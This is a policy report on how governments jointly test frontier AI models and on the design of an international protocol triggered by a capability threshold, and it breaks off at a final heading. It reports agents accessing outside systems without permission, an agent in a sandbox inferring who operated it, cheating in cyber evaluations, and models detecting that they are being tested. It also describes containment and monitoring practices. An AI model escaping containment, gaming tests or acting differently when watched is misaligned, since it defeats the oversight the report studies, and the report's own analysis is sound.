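These tests are still the closest governments have come to the joint testing that a common protocol would require. Officials from two countries had early access to the same unreleased model and looked for dangerous abilities. But a planned release and a voluntary agreement with the developer triggered the tests. A less capable model from the same company could also have been tested, while a more capable one from a company without an agreement would not have been.

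### Three exercises by ten governments

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They have run three joint testing exercises.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | General knowledge, invented claims in answers about a supplied text, and ability in several languages | Whether models follow safety rules as well in other languages as in English | AI agents: leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking |
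| **Models** | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 | Six roles filled by unnamed models, labelled A to F |
| **Languages** | Several | Ten | Nine, for leaks and fraud |
| **Leaders** | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Singapore (leaks and fraud), United Kingdom (hacking) |

The November 2024 exercise was a pilot and covered subjects that had little to do with catastrophic risk. Developers do most of their safety training and testing in English, and the February 2025 exercise addressed that practical gap. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), the participants also wanted a better shared method for testing in many languages. Kenya, France, Canada, Australia, South Korea and the European Commission joined the three leaders.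 The United States is not listed as a participant in that exercise or the one on agents.

Participants concluded from the first two exercises that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes", as UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* puts it. The third exercise, on agents, was the largest. Its main purpose was to find out which changes matter, and participants cared less about how the models scored.

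#### Leaks and fraud in nine languages

Singapore's team gave two models about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools of the kind an agent might have in an office. An agent passed if it behaved safely. Other members translated the tasks into languages including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. This turned out to be harder than translating a question because someone has to decide, for example, whether to translate the name of a tool that the agent must call.

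The agents did badly, passing only about 40 percent of the runs in English. That was slightly better than the average for other languages, though in some categories the agents did worse in English. The best result in any language was about 57 percent for one model and 35 percent for the other. In the earlier exercise, which tested models only in conversation, the best results reached about 99 percent. The two exercises used different models and topics, so their results aren't strictly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that a model that refuses a harmful request in conversation may still do something harmful when it has tools.

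Nobody could read every record closely in nine languages, so two other models judged the records and people checked their judgments. One model disagreed with the human reviewers about 23 percent of the time and the other about 28 percent. In most languages, the models missed nuances and inconsistencies, which made them more lenient than the reviewers.

For a threshold, the direction of such errors matters more than their number. Suppose people would pass 40 percent of an agent's runs and a judge disagrees with them on 23 percent of the runs. If the judge wrongly passes as many runs as it wrongly fails, its pass rate will also be about 40 percent. If all its errors are wrongly passed runs, its pass rate will be 63 percent. With a pass mark of 50 percent, two governments could reach opposite decisions about the same runs if one used the judge and the other used people.

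#### Three laboratories and one hacking test

For the hacking tests, teams from the United Kingdom, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two models on two public benchmarks. They first checked that their equipment gave consistent results by using identical settings: ten attempts at each task, up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and the same temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Each team then changed different settings, and five members divided up the records to read.

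A higher temperature made one model less accurate and hardly affected the other. Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes with either. One model gave up early, while the other kept going and used its tokens without achieving much. UK AISI warns that a more capable model might make good use of the higher limit, in which case testers who kept the old limit would underestimate it. So a common protocol probably shouldn't fix the number of tokens, but could require testers to raise the limit until more tokens stop helping.

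Faults in the test itself made the results harder to interpret. The models ran into bugs in the simulated computers on between 13 and 40 percent of the tasks they failed. Those tasks could still be solved another way, so the bugs don't necessarily explain the failures. Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 tasks and bugs affected 28 of its 70 failures, the top of the range. Its score is 30 percent if testers count those 28 tasks as failures, 42 percent if they leave them out (30 of 72), and 58 percent if they assume it would have solved them all on working machines. METR had a similar problem in deciding how to treat cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol.

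The participants acknowledged that they had tested few models, tried few variations and had little time. Their results are therefore more useful as a list of things to check than as estimates of each effect's size. For the same reason, the exercises don't establish how much two competent laboratories' results would differ on a current model, which governments would want to know before relying on each other's tests.

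#### Did a threshold start any of these exercises?

Capability thresholds do not seem to have triggered these joint tests. The Network's members chose the subjects in advance, and at least some of the timing followed the diplomatic calendar. Australia published its account of the language exercise on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. Developers had already released the models named in the first two exercises for anyone to download. In the exercise on agents, the participants concealed which models they had used, so no government could have acted on the scores.

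This was a reasonable way to do research, because laboratories comparing methods are better off with an ordinary model that everyone can run than with a dangerous one that only a few people may use. But it means the Network has not practised the steps that crossing a threshold would trigger, such as getting urgent access to an unreleased model, handling dangerous results or agreeing on a verdict.

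### From safety to measurement

In 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They now describe its purpose as strengthening the science behind AI testing. The new name leaves out "safety", which the American and British institutes had already removed from their own names.

American policy is probably part of the reason. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), American participation aims for technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A group with that outlook can agree more easily on how to count a model's successes than on when to stop its release. The narrower purpose also has an advantage, because members that disagree about regulation can still use the same methods.

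Members first published a list of points of agreement under the new name in February 2026, having drafted it around a meeting in San Diego the previous December. Most of the points are normal practice in any careful laboratory. Evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, check the records for faults and state how uncertain the results are. They should also write the main findings so that officials without technical training can understand them.

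UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the participants did not settle whether evaluations should use "risk models", meaning explanations of how the thing being measured could lead to harm. An evaluator can rank models on a public benchmark without one, but a government needs one to set a threshold, because the risk model connects a score of, say, 60 percent to a particular danger. The participants also did not agree on how flexible a report template should be, how to test whole AI systems instead of models alone, or which results evaluators should keep secret.

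UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the answers that some members have since published. Canada's institute argues for openness about aims and methods but would withhold test questions on weapons and hacking, along with successful jailbreaks. France's institute recommends that evaluators with little money first ask what decision their work will inform and which results would change it. They would then start with light tests and run deeper ones only if those find something. This is close to the two-stage approach that companies and some researchers favour, although the French institute proposes it to save money.

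### What the 2026 guidance standardises

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, in July 2026, when its members met in Seoul alongside a machine-learning conference. *Best Practice* is for third-party evaluators, particularly new ones, who run existing, automatically scored tests.

Its most useful distinction is between how a model produces its answers and how testers score them. Testers should always score in the same way, because otherwise differences in scores could come from the grading. How far they should standardise the prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the test, as with GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3. To find out what a model can do, testers may need different settings for different models. The temperature experiment is a small example, because a high setting would have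 put one of the two models at a disadvantage.

Under the guidance, as under METR's 2024 protocol, testers keep the tasks for adjusting prompts separate from those for the final score, so that tailoring the prompts doesn't inflate the score. As a starting point, the Network suggests using 2 to 5 tasks for early exploration, 70 to 80 percent of the tasks for adjusting the prompts, and 20 to 30 percent for the final score.

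This advice is sound but hard to follow when there are few tasks. A benchmark of 40 hacking challenges, split this way, might leave 10 for the final score. If the model solves 5 of them, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate runs from 19 to 81 percent, which is too wide for almost any threshold. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of tasks matters more. Since nobody has hundreds of realistic hacking or biology tasks to spare, testers of dangerous abilities will often have to choose between a biased score and an imprecise one.

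Other recommendations address faults like those found in the joint exercises. Testers should check a sample of an automated judge's decisions against those of people, read the records of failed runs, and note which company's servers they used to run the model. The choice of server matters because a provider may serve a compressed version of a model that is cheaper to run but noticeably worse. Two laboratories could then believe they had tested the same model when in effect they hadn't. If a model's output mentions that it is being tested, testers should report this with its score, and they shouldn't assume that a model hasn't detected the test just because its output never mentions it.

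In its glossary, the Network recommends preregistration, in which testers write down and approve their experiments, and even a draft report, before they receive the model. This would let them decide in advance how to count bugs, cheating and refusals.

The guidance offers little on the tests that matter most for dangerous abilities, because the Network excluded expert red-teaming, tests of agents and uplift trials. It also excluded how to interpret results, so a laboratory could follow every recommendation and still have no way to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. The members plan to cover agents next. The guidance isn't binding, even on the members, and it doesn't oblige the United States to use these methods in the classified tests under Executive Order 14409.

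### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 heads of government, company executives and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting ended with a declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted a day after the meeting, lists nine countries as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Early reports named six. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Some press reports add a tenth, Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. No official EU representative took part, according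 to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, although the EU has the most developed rules.

The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools. The framework is to focus on hacking, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of human control. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository that could hold testing methods, benchmarks and results. They named the Network as one body that could help make results comparable.

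If the signatories keep this promise, outsiders will be able to compare findings from different governments and companies, which is nearly impossible now. But the promise covers only what is "non-sensitive". Results on ordinary safety problems will be easy to publish, while Canada's institute would withhold the sort of finding on which a capability threshold would depend, such as that a model can help make a particular pathogen. A repository could still record that a test took place and whether the model passed, but the signatories haven't said that it will.

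#### Is there a threshold in it?

The declaration sets no capability threshold or other trigger for the common evaluations. Signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so each country can choose its own. This commitment is odd for the American companies that signed, because their government did not sign and has made its tests voluntary.

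Developers in Paris also promised to build mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. They did not say when they would use these mechanisms, although companies in Seoul had undertaken to name the level of risk at which they would stop. Their promise to support independent evaluation applies "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in ways consistent with existing arrangements, so a company could probably keep it without changing its practices.

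The text comes closest to a trigger in its passage on warnings. The signatories see value in classifying incidents the same way and in sharing information about serious incidents and "material precursor signals of serious harm". A model scoring far higher than expected on a test of weapons knowledge might count as such a signal, but the signatories have not defined the term. They promised only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperation would help.

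They also cite a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" as one of the earlier efforts that prepared the way, along with the Seoul commitments and a meeting of the UN Security Council. They don't explain what the call demands or adopt any limit from it.

#### The criticism from CeSIA

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports CeSIA's complaint that the declaration "lacks teeth" and notes that it sets no shared risk limits. Both points are fair. The French presidency's announcement also gave no timetable or penalties (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026).

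In an earlier essay, *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, CeSIA called for an international agency modelled on the one for nuclear energy, which writes safety standards and sends inspectors. The new agency would set common red lines and check that countries and companies respected them. CeSIA accepts that data centres are very different from nuclear plants but thinks some of the same methods would work. It expects voluntary principles to end up neglected, evaded or ignored.

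The Paris signatories can be defended on the grounds that a common way of measuring has to come before a common threshold, or at least with it. If two laboratories can score the same runs at 40 and 63 percent because one used a lenient automated judge, a treaty that set the threshold at 50 percent would cause more disputes than it settled. But the ministers in Seoul also promised preparatory work, and nothing in the new declaration makes it more likely that the work will lead to a limit this time. A date for the first version of the framework would have helped.

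The framework also faces a practical difficulty, because much of the expertise it needs belongs to governments that haven't promised to build it. Only four of the nine governments that signed the declaration (Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom) are members of the Network in their own right. Singapore, which led or helped to lead all three joint exercises, did not sign, and neither did the United States or the EU. The declaration is open to new signatories, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

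### Britain's plans for the G20

The next opportunity may come in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20, a group of major economies. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Paris meeting he intended to put AI at the forefront of that presidency, according to Libnanews. He wants to advance international standards and offered the expertise of UK AISI, which has coordinated the Network during 2026.

The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, none of which signed in Paris, so it is a better place to seek a shared threshold. Agreement would be harder to reach there, however, because the group works by consensus and its declarations don't bind its members. The United States and China, the two largest AI powers, have also begun a separate dialogue. Japan did sign in Paris, but its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. Burnham's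 plans, as reported so far, mention standards and the benefits of AI for medicine but not a capability threshold.

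## What would an international protocol triggered by a shared threshold have to specify?

If the G20 or any other group of governments adopted a shared capability threshold, the agreement would also have to specify who reports a model and when, who tests it and in what condition, how much effort the testers must make, what happens if two institutes disagree, and what a developer must do once its model has crossed the threshold. No government appears to have published a draft that covers all of this. Researchers have proposed several international arrangements, each of which covers some of these points.

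### Four proposals

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a design borrowed from nuclear energy. National regulators would oversee large training runs, and an International AI Agency would write common standards and check compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. Under a separate agreement, countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips.

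Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose certifying countries instead of companies. They base this partly on the UN's aviation agency, which checks whether a country supervises its airlines properly but does not supervise the airlines itself.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty under which countries would keep developing AI but agree in advance to pause if testers found the risk unacceptable.

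At the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers and regulators about any of these.

| | What brings a model under scrutiny | Who checks | What follows |
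|---|---|---|---|
| **Belfield** | About 10<sup>26</sup> training operations for advance notice; tests before release for smaller models too | National regulators and independent testers, monitored by an international agency | Regulators may withhold release; countries without certified rules can't import advanced chips |
| **Trager and colleagues** | National rules that meet an international minimum | An international organisation that certifies countries | Certified countries may refuse AI-related goods from uncertified ones and refuse to sell them chips |
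| **Scholefield and colleagues** | A threshold for training compute | An international network of AI safety institutes, through audits of models, security and management | The institutes may pause development |
| **International Dialogues** | Registration above compute or capability thresholds; five red lines | Developers must show they won't cross a line; an international audit checks national rules | Countries whose rules fall short lose access to global markets |

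The red lines come closest to shared capability thresholds, because most of them describe something a model can do. But they would need a lot of work before anyone could test for them. The word "substantially" in the red lines is as hard to define as "significantly" in the companies' frameworks. A ban would also need an earlier warning point, like those in the frameworks.

None of the four proposals appears to include a pass mark for a particular test or a rule for handling conflicting results. This is understandable, since they were written before governments had much experience of testing, but a real agreement could easily break down over either omission.

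### Notice, and a gate before internal use

A two-stage protocol starts with a trigger that is easy to check, and someone has to report that a model has met it. In Belfield's plan, a company tells its own government before it begins a large training run. Regulators might later ask for a "safety case", a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually require the company to get permission, as they do for rocket launches. The institutes would also need a secure way to pass such notices to one another. A company's planned start date is useful to its competitors, so a home government could tell its partners only that a model has met the trigger.

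Heron, the invented model trained with 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, would be well below Belfield's line. Its developer would not have to give notice, although someone would still test Heron before release. Belfield says his scenarios would be "much less motivating" if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made computing power less important. A protocol written now would probably need a second trigger, such as a short cyber test that developers run on saved versions during training. OpenAI's perplexity measure might also serve as an early signal.

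The protocol then has to say what the developer can't do until the full tests are finished. Banning only public release would not be enough, because some dangers can arise earlier. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists three: misuse by insiders, theft, and harmful actions by the system itself.

An international gate could be placed where OpenAI already requires a safety review, after research in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and before employees use the model for practical work. This would work less well at a company that lets its researchers use new models for everyday work from the start. Even at OpenAI, a model in training already takes actions inside its sandbox, so the gate would also need rules on containment during training.

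An early gate would make developers wait before using their best model. If each institute took 20 business days, the European Code's example, two institutes working in parallel would delay Heron by four weeks. Five working one after another would delay it by 20 weeks, and by then a competitor might have a better model.

### Who gets the model, and in what condition

Britain's experience shows how insecure access to models can be without an agreement. UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, so it relies on voluntary arrangements (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until the US government had tested them. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* notes that Politico's sources were anonymous.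 It also quotes a letter from UK AISI saying Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1 when it was released. The letter confirms the lack of access but not the reason for it.

The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced on 12 October that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he was confident that the testing would continue but said a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A company's consent is therefore not enough, and a protocol would also have to commit the developer's home government not to block foreign testers, or at least to state the grounds on which it could.

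The protocol would have to specify who runs the tests. The home country's institute could test alone, which is quick and keeps secrets in one place. It could also work with one foreign institute, or governments could license private testers to add capacity. UK AISI argued in 2024 that state institutes have an advantage over private testers because they can use intelligence about actual threats when designing tests. If a threshold binds several countries, testing by the home institute and one foreign institute seems the least that the other countries would accept.

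The testers need more than one version of Heron. A version that rarely refuses shows what a thief or a skilled jailbreaker could get out of it, and the version with all its safeguards shows what an ordinary customer could. The testers also need the best tools the developer's own staff use with it. The protocol has to spell this out, because a company could satisfy a promise of "access to the model" by giving the testers an ordinary customer account.

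### A common core of tests

Two institutes can compare results only if they have run some of the same tests, but they don't have to share all of them. One workable design has public practice tasks, a secret core that all the institutes use, and extra tasks that each institute keeps to itself. The public tasks let developers prepare, and the unpublished ones make it harder to train a model for the test. Suppose a model solves 70 percent of the public tasks but only 40 percent of a set of secret core tasks, although earlier models did equally well on both. The institutes would suspect that the public tasks had been in its training data and would rely on the secret core.

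Government testers already have parts of such a protocol. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, NIST launched a programme in July 2026 that evaluates models using "sequestered" data, which testers keep out of developers' reach. UK AISI lets anyone use its testing software, Inspect, and in June it began releasing more of the system behind its own tests because it thinks this makes testing easier for others. Common software would remove some accidental differences between laboratories, though a bug in it would affect all of them.

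#### Material that is dangerous in itself

Secrecy keeps test scores valid and also keeps dangerous information from spreading. A good biology test may contain the steps that an amateur usually gets wrong, along with the right answers, and the record of a successful cyber test may include a working exploit. Each additional institute that holds a copy of these materials gives thieves another place to steal them from.

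The protocol would have to specify whether the institute sends its test questions to the developer or the developer sends its model weights to the institute. The developer could read any questions run on its servers, but sending out the weights risks losing its most valuable property. For most cyber tasks, the institute can probably send the questions, provided the developer keeps no record of them. For the most hazardous biology tasks, each institute could write its own questions to a shared specification and exchange only scores and difficulty ratings with the others. Their results would be less comparable, but a leak at one institute would not expose the others' material.

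#### How hard to try

The protocol also has to set a minimum testing effort, or an institute could produce a low score by testing poorly. UK AISI reports that raising the limit on computing power in tests of AI agents changes their measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks they can solve, and how fast the frontier appears to move. A low fixed limit would therefore also distort the trend governments use to predict the next model's abilities.

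The protocol should specify at least the tools, the computing budget, the time spent on prompts, and whether testers may train the model further. The institutes also have to agree on how to count cheating, which UK AISI found in all of its cyber evaluations.

### Containment

In 2026, AI agents being tested at several organisations accessed outside systems without permission. A protocol that requires dangerous-capability tests in several countries would create more places where this could happen, so it should let testers receive a model only if they can contain it.

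UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and, before resuming, tightened control of internet access, began monitoring runs as they happen and reconsidered the design of its tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute had given agents internet access because real attackers have it. Restricting that access may lower a model's score, so if country A cuts its agents off and country B doesn't, their results for the same model may differ. The protocol would have to specify the same access for both. They could also use a simulated internet containing copies of the sites and tools that an attacker would need.

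American agencies have written down much of what a containment standard could require. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices, including validating the monitoring systems, verifying containment before agents resume work after an accident, and notifying the government. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI.)

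National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* highlights the instruction to design controls on the expectation that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". It also describes the agencies' advice to use a fresh set of machines for each run, let agents contact only approved addresses, and bring in independent auditors. The guidance defines both incidents and near misses. If institutes reported near misses to one another, they could fix a weakness before it caused an accident elsewhere.

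The set-up would have to be tested in practice as well as inspected on paper. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet, escape security boundaries or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. An institute could have to pass a similar exercise every year, and again before it received a much more capable model. Leaks of information to the model matter too. When UK AISI put an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, it identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed some of the institute's recent research activity, despite initial countermeasures.

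Few countries could meet such a standard soon. The others could send staff to a shared site. This would be cheaper and probably safer than building ten mediocre sites, but it would give the host country a lot of influence.

### Two institutes, two results

Suppose Heron's developer is in country A, and Heron passes the short cyber test that serves as the trigger. The institutes of countries A and B then each run the same simulated network attack 20 times. Under the protocol, a model crosses the threshold if it completes the attack in at least 25 percent of runs. Country A's institute records 2 successes (10 percent) and country B's records 7 (35 percent).

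| Rule | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Average** | 9 of 40, or 22.5% | Below the threshold, and the developer may proceed |
| **Highest result** | 7 of 20, or 35% | Over the threshold, and the safeguards apply |
| **Joint retest** | None yet | Undecided, and the developer waits or proceeds depending on the protocol |

The gap could have arisen without a mistake by either institute. If Heron's true success rate were the same in both laboratories, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in eight.

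Averaging uses all the data, but it treats good and bad testing alike. If country A's team gave Heron poor tools, the 2 successes it recorded reflect the team's testing more than the model's ability, and averaging them with a competent team's result understates that ability. A government could therefore protect its own company by testing badly.

Taking the highest result removes that temptation but causes more false alarms as more institutes take part. If Heron's true rate were 15 percent, well below the threshold, one institute would have about a 17 percent chance of recording 5 or more successes in 20 runs. The chance that at least one institute did so would be 31 percent with two institutes and 61 percent with five. An institute that wanted to hold back a foreign competitor could also keep trying set-ups until one produced a high score.

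A joint retest is the fairest of the three, if the institutes read each other's records first. They might find that 2 of country B's 7 successes came from a flaw in the scoring software. That would leave 5 of 20, or exactly 25 percent, which counts as a crossing only because the protocol says "at least" 25 percent. Or they might find that country A's team stopped each run at 2 million tokens, while country B's team stopped at 10 million.

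Suppose it was the token limit. The institutes jointly run the attack another 60 times with the higher limit, and Heron succeeds 18 times, or 30 percent. The exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 19 to 43 percent, so they still can't tell with that confidence which side of the threshold Heron is on. Under METR's 2024 rule, the developer would have to treat Heron as over the threshold, but under a rule that required proof of danger, it would not. Governments would have to agree on the burden of proof before they knew whose model it would affect.

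More runs would reduce the uncertainty. A model that succeeded in 15 of 100 runs would have an interval of about 9 to 24 percent, enough to clear it even under METR's rule. UK AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps testing where the uncertainty is high and stops where an estimate is precise or stable. If the institutes used a similar tool, they would have to set the stopping rule beforehand.

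The best rule probably combines parts of all three. If the records show that one institute tested more competently, its result should stand, because the threshold concerns what the model can do when skilled people use it. If they show no difference in quality, the institutes should pool their runs and add more. Until the dispute is settled, the developer should treat Heron as over the threshold, with a deadline of perhaps 20 business days so that nobody can hold a model back by prolonging the dispute.

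### Accepting a result from elsewhere

Country C, which did no testing, now has to decide whether to accept the verdict, accept the measurements but reach its own verdict, or insist on testing Heron again.

The most realistic option seems to be for countries to accept each other's test results. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has used this approach for chemicals since 1981. If a laboratory follows the agreed test methods and standards of good practice, the other members must accept its data, but each decides whether to restrict the chemical. A similar AI protocol would spare developers from repeated tests without requiring every country to tolerate the same amount of risk. AI results would also need an expiry date, because they become outdated much sooner than chemical results.

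Trager and colleagues propose certifying whole countries, which would settle in advance whose test results count. This would need fewer international inspectors than monitoring every company and would expose fewer trade secrets. Its weakness is that a country with excellent rules can still have a careless laboratory. Belfield's agency would monitor companies and data centres and might inspect them itself. That would make such a laboratory easier to find, but countries would be less likely to sign the treaty. He regards the two designs as ends of a spectrum. Countries could, for instance, begin with certification and add inspections only for the few sites able to train a frontier model. Rival governments might still not believe one another's certificates.

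### What a crossing obliges people to do

The mildest consequence is a duty to tell other governments, so they can warn hospitals, banks and power companies. A stronger one would require safeguards before internal use or release. The regulators Belfield proposes could go further and order more tests, stronger safeguards or extra training, and refuse release until the results were acceptable. Scholefield and colleagues would let the institutes pause development altogether. In an earlier, 2024 version, Barten wanted at least the United States and China to promise to halt unsafe training once their institutes judged that AI was close to escaping human control.

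These responses suit different levels of evidence. Heron's result, 18 successes in 60 runs against a threshold of 25 percent, justifies a warning and some safeguards. It would be weak evidence for stopping all similar training in a dozen countries. A protocol could therefore have more than one level. For example, if Heron also completed attacks against active defenders, the developer would have to stop increasing Heron's abilities until the institutes had checked the developer's security.

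Any agreement to pause must also specify how the pause ends. Otherwise, a government that signed would give the other parties an indefinite veto over its industry. The treaty could list what the developer must demonstrate to end the pause, such as containment that withstands an agreed attack, and set a deadline for the institutes to reply.

Belfield would enforce the rules through access to advanced chips. A government could deny a large cluster to a company that refused oversight, and exporting countries could deny chips to a government that had no certified rules. This would work as long as few companies could make such chips and their host countries took part. It would do little about models already trained.

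#### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer has published a model's weights, no institute can recall them, so every decision has to come before publication. Testers should also fine-tune the model, because users will. In October 2026, UK AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering was effective, but its effect might not last through fine-tuning.

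An agreement that left out open-weight developers would give defenders only a limited time before open models caught up. UK AISI found in 2026 that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If a closed model crossed a cyber threshold on 1 January, a downloadable model of similar ability might appear between May and the beginning of August. Defenders who knew about the crossing could use those months to fix their systems, which is a good reason to make the warning compulsory even if governments can't agree on anything else.

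The British and American institutes have already jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open model. They found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability. If it had been ahead, they could have warned defenders but not withdrawn the model.

### Changing the threshold later

A treaty that fixed a score on a particular test would soon be out of date. Governments could put the principles in the treaty and the numbers in an annex that is easier to amend. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, works this way. If its members fail to reach consensus, they can use a two-thirds vote to adjust the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. The change binds all of them without a new round of ratification.

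The trigger and the danger threshold need different rules for when they can change. The parties can reasonably raise a compute trigger over time, as Belfield expects, once experience shows that models of a certain size are harmless. They should move the danger threshold only if the danger has changed, for instance because defenders have fixed the weaknesses that an attack relied on. To guard against the threshold being loosened quietly, the parties could require published reasons and a larger majority for loosening it than for tightening it. A threshold set too strictly by mistake would then be hard to correct, so the first numbers should perhaps expire after a year unless the parties renew them.

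Tests also stop being useful once their tasks leak or every model solves them. To set an equivalent threshold on a new test, institutes can run the old and new tests on the same older models. If a model that scored right at the old threshold of 25 percent scores 10 percent on a harder test, the new threshold is about 10 percent. They need several such models, since one might happen to be good at the new tasks.

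### Who would write it

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) considers three groups that could do the technical work. The smallest is the ten countries and the EU that signed the Seoul Declaration, a leaders' statement from the 2024 summit. The second adds China, and the third is open to all countries. The Seoul group would probably finish first, since its members' institutes already work together. But China has some of the strongest open-weight developers, and a protocol that left them out would be much less useful for open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release.

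UK AISI has started work on some of what an international protocol would have to specify. Its research agenda already included turning findings into international protocols. On 22 September 2026, the prime minister told the UN General Assembly that Britain would work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. Three weeks later, the institute published its own plans in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which argues that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices for managing its risks, especially now that those risks appear during development. The institute wants to work out better practices with developers and other technical bodies, and thinks these could later inform formal standards.

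This is useful groundwork for the parts of a protocol on containment and internal use, where the Network's guidance is least helpful. But UK AISI is "not seeking to mandate requirements", and the plan is more about how companies should work than about what should happen when a model crosses a shared threshold.

Voluntary practices can still become rules. Belfield points out that if the institutes agreed on the steps for a particular kind of test, and each country wrote those steps into its regulations, the result would already be an international standard. The EU could do this through its Code of Practice. Britain would first need a law that lets its institute demand the model.

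## Could governments trust one another's test results?

A government that accepts another country's test results relies on claims it mostly can't check. Suppose country A reports that the model Heron is below the shared threshold. Country B needs to know that A has declared every model that met the trigger, that A's testers examined the version of Heron people are using, and that they made a serious effort to bring out its abilities. If Heron was over the threshold, B also needs to know that the developer did what the agreement required.

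The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that developers' reports on themselves don't replace outside verification. Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of twelve Chinese and Western researchers, took up the problem for the two leading AI powers in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026). They look at how to turn broad goals into claims specific enough to check, such as "this file succeeded in 15 of 100 runs" rather than "our models are safe". They discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Roughly, a government can send people to look, ask for a mathematical proof, or rely on equipment in the data centre. They caution that some of these mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research and testing by researchers, officials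 and companies.

### Has every model been declared?

A large training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Governments can already compare a company's declarations with chip sales, power use, satellite pictures and reports from employees or spies. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would halt dangerous advances in AI. They propose enforcing its limits on training by tracking AI chips.

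A small error in the chip count could hide a training run. If a country has a million chips and inspectors can account for 99 percent of them, the missing 10,000 could train Heron in about 35 days. A distilled model would need far fewer chips. If the trigger is a score on a short cyber test, outsiders have nothing to count, because a data centre looks the same from outside when a model gets better at hacking.

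Researchers are working on chips, and devices attached to them, that would record what kind of work the chips do. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford and other institutions, concludes that even under pessimistic assumptions, countries could verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Existing hardware would be enough for some agreements, while others would need major investment.

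### Is the tested model the one in use?

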